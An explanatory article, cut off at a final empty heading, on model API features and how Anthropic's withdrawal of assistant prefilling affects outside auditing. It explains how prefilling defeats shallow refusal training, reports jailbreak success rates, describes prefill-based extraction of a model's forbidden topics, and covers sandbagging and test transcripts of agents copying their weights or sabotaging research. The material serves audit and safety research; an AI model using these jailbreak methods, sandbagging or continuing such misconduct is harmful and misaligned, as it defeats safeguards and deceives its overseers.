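# Restricting model API features and researchers' ability to audit model behaviour

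## What a model API exposes and how outsiders study models through it

A model API (application programming interface) lets outside software send text to a language model and get text back while the model stays on the provider's servers. OpenAI sells access to its GPT models this way, as do Anthropic with Claude and Google with Gemini. Some other developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model outputs. Anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can inspect or change every part of it, while an API customer can do only what the interface permits.

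Academic researchers, non-profit groups and journalists study commercial models through the same interface that businesses use to build products. A feature that a developer regards as a convenience, such as the option to write the first few words of the model's reply, can be a researcher's main tool. If the provider removes it, both groups lose it.

### A request and a reply

A request contains a list of messages, each with a role. The system prompt gives standing instructions, usually from the product's developer. User messages contain what the person types, and assistant messages contain the model's replies. According to Anthropic's API reference page *Create a Message*, the company trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns; the customer supplies the earlier turns and the model generates the next one.

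The model receives a conversation as one long piece of text. An older format of Anthropic's API made this visible because the customer wrote the whole exchange as a single string, with the system prompt at the front and a short marker before each speaker's words. Roles are labels within that text. The model has learned to treat text differently depending on its label, but nothing in the text proves who wrote each part.

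By default, the API keeps no memory between requests, so the customer resends the full conversation each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the earlier assistant messages need not come from the model, so the customer can write them. Full-turn insertion means placing a complete, invented assistant message in the history. Assistant prefilling means putting the customer's assistant message last in the list, so that the model continues from its final word.

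Anthropic's guide illustrates prefilling with a three-option quiz question about the Latin word for ant. The customer adds an assistant message that reads "The answer is (" and limits the reply to one token. The API returns only the letter C. Such a request returns an error on newer Claude models.

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. If x stands for everything in the request and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of that exact reply is a product:

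P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so an early token can change everything that follows. The product also shrinks very fast as tokens are added. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 7 in 10 billion, so people add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities.

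The same formula shows what a prefill does. Split the reply into an opening and a remainder: the probability of the whole is the probability of the opening, times the probability of the remainder given that opening. A prefill fixes the opening by hand and samples only the remainder. Suppose a model would open a reply a certain way once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who wants to see what comes after that opening needs about 10,000 requests per example without prefilling, and one request with it. (Whether the continuation is typical of the model's unprompted behaviour is a separate and harder question.)

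### The controls

Not every provider offers all of the following features, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* states that support differs between the company's own models.

- Prefilling lets the customer write the start of the reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide, recommended it for fixing an output format, skipping preambles and keeping a character consistent in role-play.
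- Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in the reply. OpenAI's interface has an option to return up to 20 of the likeliest candidates at each position as well.
- Temperature makes the draw more or less random. A related setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the likeliest tokens, and another, logit bias, raises or lowers the score of chosen tokens, to the point of banning or forcing them.
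- Thinking display determines how much of a model's reasoning, which it writes before its answer, the customer gets to read.
- Forced tool use makes the model call an outside function, such as a database lookup, where it might otherwise have answered in prose.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples that the customer supplies.

The software divides every logit by the temperature, T, before converting logits to probabilities, so token i gets the probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where z is the logit. If there are two candidate tokens and their logits differ by 2, the software picks the one with the higher logit 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% of the time at 0.5, and 73% of the time at 2. A researcher who wants repeatable answers lowers the temperature, and one who wants to see the range of things a model might do leaves it at 1 or raises it.

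When Anthropic puts the ant question to a newer model without a prefill and with the thinking display off, the response begins with a thinking block. The block's text field is empty because the request did not ask for a summary. The letter C follows, and it is the only one of the 32 billed output tokens that the customer can read.

### Audits, elicitation and red-teaming

An audit here means a systematic examination of a model's behaviour, capabilities or aims by someone who must report what they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a formal review against standards, policies or procedures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) includes work by academics and journalists that no law requires, and sorts auditors by their relation to the company: internal auditors work there, external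 auditors have a contract with it, and third-party auditors have neither tie. Third-party auditors sometimes do not tell the company about the audit, in which case they have only the public interface to work with.

Elicitation means drawing out a capability or behaviour that a model has but does not show by default. For dangerous capabilities, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at what a motivated bad actor could get out of the model with a comparable effort at prompting, fine-tuning or extra computation. The paper acknowledges that this target has no clear cutoff, since some further trick will always improve the score a little.

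Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail, to find weaknesses before others do. Policy documents treat it as a more institutional activity. The 2023 US executive order quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), for example, describes a structured effort, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. But a lot of red-teaming happens without the developer's help.

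### Levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as token probabilities. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate values computed on the way to an output) and its gradients, which measure how the output would change if the weights changed. Cen and Alur compare a black-box auditor to someone allowed to crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone also allowed to take it apart. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

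Researchers draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, even if the provider keeps the weights on its own servers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on custom data and control over sampling as grey-box access. Their black-box category can include access to the model's raw reasoning, a version without safety training, and the option to switch off the filters that screen requests. A member of the public with an API key has none of these but is also a black-box auditor.

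Neither paper's table of access methods lists prefilling. By their definitions, it counts as black-box access because it only widens the range of inputs and reveals nothing about the model's internals. A provider can therefore reduce access by removing prefilling and still accurately say that outsiders have black-box access.

Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum, because it yields evidence about the model that people will use, and because the same test works on systems of different design. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. These positions are compatible, and Cen and Alur accept that some audits need token probabilities or more.

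### Why a clean result is weak evidence

An auditor who finds a model helping with a crime has shown that it will do so, at least under those conditions, but what the auditor can conclude from finding nothing depends on how good the search was.

Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that never gives a false positive. If the method detects the behaviour 90% of the time when it is present, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 9%. If the method detects it only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 47%. Both audits could accurately report "no evidence of the behaviour", although the auditor learns almost nothing from the second.

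Cen and Alur apply the logic of hypothesis testing to audits. An auditor usually starts by presuming that the system complies with some requirement, then looks for evidence strong enough to reject that presumption. Such a test can show that a system fails, but it cannot produce statistically significant confirmation that the system passes. Cen and Alur point out that a company presumed compliant has no incentive to give the auditor more evidence, because weak evidence leaves the presumption in place. If the company instead had to show that its system complies, it would want the auditor to be well equipped.

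Auditors can miss a behaviour that a model has, often because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. They have to guess which inputs are relevant, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable at finding failures outside ordinary test sets. One example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Public APIs make this problem worse. Charnock and colleagues note that a released model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that limits on the number of requests can leave an evaluator with too few samples for a statistically meaningful result.

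A model may also do worse on a test than it could, a behaviour that researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) shows formally that behavioural tests can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. In the paper's framework, pressing the tested model harder does not remove this limit, though a more discerning evaluator can shift it. Better elicitation through an API therefore cannot overcome every kind of concealment. The theorem concerns what a model could do and does not estimate how often real models do it.

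A test result therefore needs a description of the tools used to produce it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a survey of academic evaluations, argues that a capability claim describes only one testing configuration unless it explains how the testers elicited the capability. The paper cites work by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, in which changing the elicitation method affected results on some tasks far more than changing the model version did. If this holds more widely, removing API features can make an unchanged model look safer or less capable.

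### Why a provider might restrict a feature

Providers have four broad kinds of reason, and the remedy for the research cost is different for each.

Preventing misuse is the most familiar reason for restricting features. A feature that helps an auditor get past a refusal also helps a criminal do so. The provider's concern here is who uses the feature, so exempting vetted researchers makes sense in principle.

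Detailed API responses also make a model easier to copy through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. In an essay reprinted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, a developer accepts that token probabilities and full reasoning would make distillation easier. Charnock and colleagues describe how outsiders can also use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Vetting helps less against copying than against crime, since a well-meaning researcher who works with several companies can carry knowledge from one to another. Contracts and technical limits are therefore needed too.

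Privacy matters most when an auditor wants training data or records of other people's conversations, and has little bearing on access to a setting like temperature. Where privacy protections apply, a company cannot choose to waive them, because data protection law such as the EU's limits what even a regulator may do with personal data.

A provider may also just want a simpler product. The essay that O'Reilly reprinted suggests that APIs lack fine control over output partly because most customers want a chat reply and don't need the complexity. The essay argues for a separate, more advanced interface instead. That seems right for research, since simplicity for most customers is no reason to deny the feature to the few who need it.

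One restriction can serve several of these purposes, and a company may have a commercial motive for a change it describes as a safety measure, or the reverse. Because outsiders cannot see a provider's motives, any account of why it withdrew a feature has to rely on what it has said in its documentation, announcements and published research, and outsiders do not know the reason if the provider has not given one.

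| Feature | What it does | Misuse feared | Research use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Fixes the opening of the reply | Starting the model on an answer it would refuse | Seeing what follows an opening the model rarely writes |
| Log-probabilities | Show how likely each token was | Distillation; working out the model's architecture | Measuring confidence; estimating rare outputs without endless sampling |
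| Temperature and other sampling settings | Change how random the output is | None obvious | Repeatable tests; a wider range of behaviour |
| Thinking display | Shows some or all of the reasoning | Distillation from reasoning text | Telling a refusal from an inability; spotting dangerous reasoning |
| Forced tool use | Makes the model call a function | None obvious | Getting a comparable action in every trial |
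| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on new examples | Undoing safety training | Bringing out dormant capabilities |

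## Why prefilling weakens refusals and how providers have withdrawn it

A model that refuses a dangerous request usually does so in its first few words. Assistant prefilling lets the customer write those words, so the model can start from a point it would almost never reach on its own. Anthropic recommended the feature in 2025 but has left it out of every Claude model launched since February 2026. Its published explanation is that most customers no longer need prefilling. Preventing misuse is an obvious alternative explanation, and how much misuse prefilling allows depends on how models learn to refuse.

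### What a supplied opening does

Safety training makes a model very likely to begin its response to a harmful request with a refusal, so the first token largely determines whether it refuses. A prefill supplies the start of a helpful answer, so the model never samples that first token. Language models give high probability to plausible continuations, and the start of an answer is usually followed by more of the answer.

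A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model opens its reply to a certain harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and with agreement 1% of the time. Suppose also that after opening with agreement, it gives the harmful answer 95% of the time and otherwise reverts to refusing. Someone who only sends the request will get the harmful answer with a probability of 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, or about once in 105 attempts, while someone who also prefills the agreement will get it 95% of the time.

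Suppose the developer trains the model further, and refusals rise from 99% to 99.9%. Simply asking now works a tenth as often, but prefilling still works 95% of the time, because the extra training changed only how the model starts its reply, and the attacker writes that start. Training helps against prefilling only if it makes the model less likely to keep complying after a compliant start. If it cut that likelihood from 95% to 20%, prefilling would work 20% of the time. Simply asking would work 0.2% of the time at the original 99% refusal rate, because the model would start to comply in 1% of cases and continue in 20% of those.

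### Shallow safety alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) popularised the term "shallow" alignment for this weakness. Alignment is shallow in this sense if safety training has changed the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the reply, just enough to produce a basic refusal.

Researchers can check for shallowness by comparing the safety-trained model with the base model at each position in a reply. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

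D = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and P(v) and Q(v) are the trained and base models' probabilities for v after the same preceding text. D is zero where the two models give the same probabilities. In the invented example, if the opening is a single choice between refusing and agreeing, and the base model would have refused 20% of the time, D at the opening is about 1.54 (using natural logarithms). If both models continue the harmful answer 95% of the time after an opening that agrees, D at that later point is zero, which means the safety training had no effect there.

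The 2024 paper also found that a model without safety training scored about as well on safety as a safety-trained one when the researchers made refusal openings more likely in the first few tokens of its responses. A model tends to continue as it began, whether it began by refusing or by answering. Training can therefore produce good results on ordinary safety tests by changing only the opening, and the paper presents evidence that common training methods take this shortcut. It also links this shallow alignment to how easily fine-tuning removes refusals.

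These results are for models from 2024. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still calls the shallowness of current models a known fact, but it cites the 2024 work for this. Attack rates on newer models are better evidence.

### Measured success rates

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested 50 configurations of open-weight models from six developers. Their main test set has 179 unambiguously harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried five versions each of 23 kinds of prefilled opening, and counted a reply as a success only if two judge models both rated it as harmful. One of the judges also scored how much the reply would help.

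On most of the large recent models, the most effective single kind of opening worked for between 74% of requests (GLM-4.7) and more than 90% (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS, among others). When a request counted as a success if any of the 115 openings worked, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model and 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones, and in one family they were less safe. Some reasoning models resisted generic openings fairly well, but openings written for the particular model worked on them.

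The 115 attempts make these figures look worse than a single try would, so the researchers also sent every request 115 times with no prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of requests under those conditions. This is less surprising than it sounds. The invented model above, which gives the harmful answer 0.95% of the time, would give it at least once in 115 attempts with a probability of about 67%. An attacker with patience hardly needs prefilling against a model whose refusals are weak, and it makes the most difference on models that otherwise refuse reliably. (The judges were language models, so all these rates measure apparent help, and some of the instructions may have been wrong.)

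The figures for hosted models come from early 2025. In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent 520 harmful requests to six models whose APIs let the user supply the opening of the reply. They compared a fixed opening with one that a second model rewrote until it worked or the tries ran out. They also combined prefilling with an existing attack that rewords the request. The table gives the percentage of requests for which a judge model found harmful content in the reply.

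| Model | Fixed opening | Optimised opening | Reworded request, no prefill | Reworded request with optimised opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91 | >99 | 90 | >99 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57 | >99 | 82 | >99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49 | 88 | 76 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 37 | 85 | 73 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | 23 | 38 | 77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 12 | 64 | 86 |

Prefilling alone worked poorly on the two Claude models, and rewording the request worked much better. Combining the reworded request with an optimised opening doubled the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues noticed that Claude's replies often broke off after a few words, and suspected that a separate filter was stopping them. A provider can run such a filter on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out.

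### The withdrawal, model by model

In its guide to prefilling, Anthropic called the feature a "powerful technique" and told customers that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve results when Claude was not performing as expected. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that in January 2025 the company extended prefilling to requests that use tools. By October 2025 the guide noted that prefilling did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers.

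The release notes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026, state that it does not support prefilling. The notes for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February, do not mention prefilling, but the *Model Migration Guide* for Claude lists both models as returning an error when a request includes a prefill. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered by invitation in April, also rejects prefills, as do Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June). Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that their successors do too. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, the new version of its model for fast, high-volume work, on 7 October.

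In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic says it withdrew prefilling because models have become intelligent enough, and good enough at following instructions, that "most use cases of prefill no longer require it". The page does not mention misuse. It says that customers used prefills to get around unnecessary refusals, but that Claude now refuses more appropriately and a clearly worded request should be enough.

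The October 2025 exception also suggests a possible technical reason. Fable 5 always has thinking switched on, so the old rule would have ruled out prefilling anyway. That reason does not explain the February change, because customers could still run Opus 4.6 without extended thinking.

Anthropic left prefilling available on models that already had it, so code that stayed on an older model kept working. It removed the feature from the Claude 4.6 models without a deprecation period, as a developer writing as ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*. Prefilling is disappearing as Anthropic retires the older models, and the company has scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026.

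The change also broke software whose developers may never have meant to use prefilling, because the API treats any conversation that ends with an assistant message as a prefill. In June 2026 a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity posted a log, under the title *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, in which the API rejected a request because the conversation did not end with a user message. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a fix in which Agno, a framework for building AI agents, adds a user message at the end. This removes the error, but the assistant's text becomes a finished message and the model starts a new reply instead of continuing it.

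The public evidence for other companies is older. Li and colleagues reported that, as of early 2025, no OpenAI model after GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted prefills, so OpenAI's customers had lost the option (or never had it) well before Anthropic's customers lost it. The researchers confirmed that two Gemini 2.0 models and DeepSeek V3 accepted prefills, but they did not test the models that Google and DeepSeek have released since.

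| Model or service | Accepts a supplied opening? |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and all later Claude models | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Yes, without extended thinking |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, without extended thinking, until it retires |
| OpenAI models after GPT-3.5 Turbo | No, as of early 2025 |
| Google Gemini | Yes on two 2.0 models in early 2025; unconfirmed for current models |
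| DeepSeek's hosted models | Yes on V3 in early 2025; unconfirmed for current models |
| Open-weight models on the user's own hardware | Yes |

### How Anthropic tested Opus 4.6

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 includes an automated audit, in which one model acts as an auditor and tries to get the tested model to behave badly. The auditor can write system prompts, invent tool results, rewind conversations and insert text into the tested model's responses. It ran about 2,400 investigations per model, and another model scored the transcripts.

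The card describes partial-turn prefill (assistant prefilling) as more powerful than full-turn insertion. But it reports a susceptibility score only for full-turn insertion, because end users can no longer prefill a partial turn on Opus 4.6. On that score, Opus 4.6 did slightly better than Opus 4.5.

Anthropic let its own auditor keep partial-turn prefilling, saying it has "some modest additional value" in getting the model to describe itself. It told the scoring model that anything Opus 4.6 did after such a prefill did not present an opportunity for real-world misuse and should not count towards many of the scores. It also told the auditor to use partial-turn prefills less, and full-turn insertion more, than in past audits. The part of the system card that covers this gives no reason for withdrawing the feature from customers.

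Leaving partial-turn prefills out of the scores makes sense for estimating what customers can do with the product, but it makes the scores less useful as a description of the model. The card mentions the scoring note only for Opus 4.6. If the scorer had no such note for Opus 4.5, which still accepts prefills, the same bad reply could count against Opus 4.5 but not Opus 4.6, and some of the difference between their misuse scores would come from the API. However, the card also states that all models got the same scoring instructions, so readers can't tell whether this happened or how much it affected the scores.

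### What the withdrawal achieves

An API that returns an error for every prefill completely stops prefill attacks on that service. The block doesn't depend on judging whether a request is harmful, and attackers can't get around it by rewording the request. This is an advantage over refusals and filters, which sometimes fail.

Withdrawing prefilling probably helps less than the open-weight figures suggest. In a 2025 test of two Claude models, prefilling mostly strengthened other attacks, which remain possible without it. Anthropic has since retired both models, so the published rates describe an earlier generation. None of these experiments measured how many people used prefilling to do harm.

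Anthropic confirms that the change does not affect full-turn insertion, so an attacker can still invent a history in which Claude has already been helping with something harmful. But the model then begins a new reply and samples its opening words again. In the invented example, a prefill sets the chance of an agreeing opening to 100%, while a made-up history might raise it from 1% to 5%, so the model would give the harmful answer 4.75% of the time.

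Withdrawing prefilling from hosted models doesn't affect open-weight models, because whoever runs the model controls the text it continues. An attacker can switch to one of them and, going by the FAR.AI results, can expect it to comply. Removing prefilling from Claude therefore matters most for harmful tasks that Claude can do and open-weight models can't. Struppek and colleagues point out that the capability gap between closed and open models has narrowed, which reduces the value of removing prefilling from hosted models alone.

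### Substitutes for developers

Most commercial uses of prefilling have a replacement. Structured outputs, which make a reply follow a format that the customer specifies, left beta testing on Anthropic's API on 29 January 2026, a week before the launch of Opus 4.6. For a multiple-choice question like the one about the Latin word for ant, the customer can list the permitted answers and the model has to return one of them. Anthropic suggests handling the other cases in ordinary text:

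- A system prompt can tell the model to skip introductory phrases, and the customer's software can delete any that slip through.
- To resume an interrupted reply, the customer quotes the last words of it in a user message and asks the model to continue from there.
- Reminders that developers used to insert in the assistant's voice during long conversations can go into the user's messages.

ProAndMax's workaround automatically turns each prefill into a system prompt instruction to begin the reply with those words. This usually works for formatting. But an instruction only makes an opening more likely. The model still generates every token itself, so it can decline to write an opening that would lead to harmful content. A provider worried about misuse would want this, but it also means the substitutes don't help a researcher who needs to see what follows an opening that the model rarely writes.

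### Training models to recover

Alternatively, the developer can pair harmful requests with openings that agree to them and train the model to refuse from there, which lowers the 95% in the invented example. *INSEP* (2026) describes a recent version that draws at random from 86 openings, in styles ranging from formal prose to code, so that the model learns to refuse after many kinds of opening. The researchers tested the model on openings that weren't used in training, since it could have memorised the ones that were.

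Training models to resist prefilling has had mixed results so far. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a training method designed mainly against other attacks. In five models prefilled with 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer, the method reduced the attack's average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. The attack still succeeded against Llama3-8B more than 83% of the time, and the paper concludes that some models may need training aimed specifically at prefilling.

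*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compared ways of preserving safety on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. Prefilling attacks succeeded 44.5% of the time with the paper's own method and 69% to 73% of the time with the alternatives. The original model's rate was 47.4%, so the paper's method prevented only about 11 more successful attacks across 384 test requests. Because the improvement was this small and the attack still worked nearly half the time, the paper's claim to have restored deep alignment seems too strong.

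Longer openings are harder to recover from. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gave models harmful openings of increasing length and checked whether they refused within the next 50 tokens. Models with earlier forms of recovery training did well after short openings but got steadily worse as the openings grew, refusing only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens. The paper proposes a method that draws on the safety behaviour a model already has, and reports refusal rates close to 100% at any length, with almost no extra refusals of harmless requests.

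*ShallowDefend* keeps the safety decision near the start of the reply but has the model write an explicit assessment of the request first. The divergence between the trained and untrained models then spreads over the whole assessment and peaks near the decision, so an attacker no longer has one short refusal to overwrite. The method seems better suited to hosted models than to open ones. A provider can stop customers from writing the assessment themselves, but someone running their own copy of the model could presumably supply a favourable assessment along with the rest of the opening.

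Models may also be getting better at recovering from prefilled openings without such methods. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that frontier models often move back towards their usual answer after an opening that contradicts their preferences, although its main test covered preferences rather than dangerous requests.

A provider can train a model to recover from a harmful prefill and also withdraw the prefilling feature. Once the feature is gone, ordinary customers cannot check whether the training worked, and the Opus 4.6 system card does not give them a partial-turn score to rely on instead.

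## What researchers used prefilling for and how far it can be trusted

Researchers have used prefilling to list the topics a model avoids, to look for traces of its training data, and to get text from it that isn't written as an assistant's reply. They have also given models invented histories of misconduct to see whether the models continue it, though that test doesn't need prefilling. How much researchers lose when prefilling is withdrawn therefore differs a lot between uses. It also depends on whether a model behaves normally after someone else has written part of its reply, and some models can detect when this has happened.

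### Finding the topics a model refuses to discuss

Most companies don't publish a full list of what they trained a model to refuse. Outsiders can test topics one at a time, but only topics they have thought of. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a crawler that gets the topics from the model instead.

The crawler asks about "a sensitive topic" and prefills the reply with a phrase like "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", so the model continues with the list. The crawler takes the first ten items and drops any that mean nearly the same as one it already has. For each new item, it asks the model to write six requests for help on that subject, then sends them back to the model. If the model refuses at least half the time, the crawler records the topic as refused and uses it to start another round.

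A prefilled model might list topics that merely sound forbidden. Researchers use the list only to find candidate topics, then test whether the model refuses them by sending requests without a prefill, so a wrong suggestion wastes only a few queries.

The researchers tested the crawler on Tulu 3, a small open model whose published safety-training data covers 36 topics. The crawler found 30 of them, according to the results table (the abstract gives 31). Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 and took fewer prompts. This result alone gives little reason to defend prefilling.

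Stronger evidence for prefilling comes from DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to reason before it answers. The crawler, which uses prefilling, revealed that this model refuses subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, which repeatedly asking the model for its forbidden topics had not. Prefilling also showed that the model had information about a subject it refused. When the researchers started its reasoning with "I know that", it described the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which it otherwise declined to discuss.

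Perplexity, an AI search company, had checked a retrained version of the DeepSeek model against a fixed set of test questions, then released it and advertised it as free of this censorship. The crawler found that a compressed copy of the model, with weights stored as 8-bit numbers, still refused political questions that the full version answered. According to the project page by Rager and colleagues, Perplexity's API served the compressed copy for a time.

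Prefilling can also help show whether one behaviour causes another. DeepSeek-R1-70B often closed its reasoning as soon as it opened it, and did so in 96% of its refusals. To test whether skipping the reasoning caused the refusals, the researchers used prefilling to force empty reasoning on 100 harmless questions, and the model refused only three. Empty reasoning is therefore mostly a sign that the model is about to refuse, which would have been hard to learn from its outputs alone.

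The crawler can only find topics that a model can name, and a model may consistently refuse a topic without being able to report that it does. The crawler also can't show whether the developer intended a refusal.

### Detecting training data

A benchmark score means little if the model saw the questions during training, and copyright holders also want to know what a company trained on. Most methods for detecting training data need log-probabilities, but *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that needs only the next token the model writes.

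The auditor cuts a document off at some position and asks the model for the next token. The auditor then repeats the question with excerpts from three similar documents, taken from the same dataset, placed in front. For position j the result is

δⱼ = (1 if correct with the excerpts, otherwise 0) − (1 if correct without them, otherwise 0)

so δ is +1 where the excerpts correct a wrong prediction, −1 where they spoil a right one, and 0 where they make no difference. Extra context usually helps a model with unfamiliar text. With memorised text it can get in the way of the model's recall. The contamination score is the share of all changed predictions that got worse.

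In one document that a small model had seen in training, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and made 11 wrong. The score is the share of changed predictions that became wrong, here 0.85. In a patent the model had not seen, the excerpts corrected 10 predictions and made 1 wrong, for a score of 0.09. Only about one prediction in ten changes, so checking every position would waste most of the requests. The method instead checks up to 16 positions where the document repeats sequences that also occur in the excerpts, which takes at most 32 requests per document.

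Lau and colleagues tested this on 11 open models with known training data. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a dataset the model was trained on scores higher than one it was not trained on. The method reached 0.95, compared with 0.73 for the best earlier black-box method and 0.96 for the best method that uses log-probabilities.

The unseen datasets were newer than the training data, so a score might reflect differences in date or subject instead of memorisation. A simple classifier that used only the texts, without any model output, reached an AUC of 0.72, so the texts did differ in ways that could affect the score. But when the researchers trained a small model on only one of two datasets, then repeated this with the other, the score was high for whichever dataset the model was trained on. This is fairly good evidence that the score measures exposure.

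The method needs a model to continue a document, but chat models have learned to answer messages instead. With prefilling, researchers can make the document the start of the model's own reply. In a comparison on five datasets, the model's top prediction was the correct token at 74.1% of positions with no chat format, 72.6% with prefilling, and 1.6% with the document in a user message.

The results on commercial models were much weaker. The researchers audited two Claude 4.5 models, two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6 for no more than $133 in total. For Kimi and DeepSeek, datasets the models had probably seen scored close to datasets from 2026. These models predict common text so well that the excerpts have few errors to correct.

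The audit failed on Claude for a different reason. Every request used a prefill, but about 93% of the replies to documents without excerpts were in the assistant's voice, and the correct token appeared at only about 1% of positions. Claude Opus 4.5 got the maximum contamination score on a set of mathematics problems, but that score depended on three changed predictions in one document. The researchers rightly declined to interpret the Claude scores.

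The researchers list the withdrawal of prefilling as a limit of their method, and it prevents them from running the audit on newer Claude models. But the audit was already unreliable on Claude models that accept prefills, so they probably lost less than it first appears.

### Text from outside the assistant's character

The contamination audit is one example of researchers using prefilling to get a model to write outside its assistant character. A chat model normally writes as a helpful assistant, but it first learned to predict all kinds of documents and can still write as something else. Researchers have to get it to do so if they want to find what the assistant character masks.

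Lau and colleagues describe a model as a mixture of modes, one of which might be continuing a document and another answering as an assistant:

P(next token | text, format) = Σ_z P_z(next token | text) × P(z | format)

Here z runs over the modes, and the format determines how likely each mode is. This is a hypothesis about why the format matters so much, and the paper doesn't test it directly. For a rough calculation, suppose the model always continues the document when there is no chat format, and the assistant mode never produces the right token. Continuing the document then gives the right token 74.1% of the time. To get the observed 1.6% with a user message, the model would have to continue the document only about 2% of the time (0.016/0.741). With a prefill, it would do so about 98% of the time.

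The Claude 4.5 results suggest that a developer can train a model to return to the assistant's voice even when the prefill contains nothing that sounds like an assistant. This is useful to a company selling an assistant, but it means that a prefill is no longer enough for researchers to get the model out of the assistant character, at least when the prefill is a bare document.

Anthropic itself can still use the technique on every Claude model, including those that reject customers' prefills.

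### Continuing a record of misconduct

In a misalignment-continuation test, researchers give a model a transcript in which an AI agent has been doing something seriously wrong, present the agent's messages as the model's own, and check what the model does next. The idea is that a well-behaved model should stop even if it has somehow started. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at UK AISI, describes a version with 500 invented transcripts.

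In the transcripts, AI agents copy their own weights to outside computers, sabotage research or get into data they have no permission to see. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 sent back any that looked unrealistic until they passed. For each test, the researchers picked a message showing misconduct from the last quarter of the transcript, cut the transcript just before it, and had the tested model write the next step. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the new step continued the misconduct and whether it admitted the earlier actions were wrong.

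GPT-5.2 avoided continuing in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 76%, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58%. Release date predicted the result better than size did. Admissions were much rarer, with Claude Opus 4.5 highest at about 48% and most models below 10%. A model that quietly returns to its task is safer than one that continues, but the user still doesn't learn that someone copied the weights.

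Wang and colleagues point out that this could be a strong test. To pass it and still misbehave elsewhere, a scheming model would have to recognise invented histories reliably and never admit to misconduct it had really begun. The test loses this strength if models can recognise invented histories.

### What can replace prefilling

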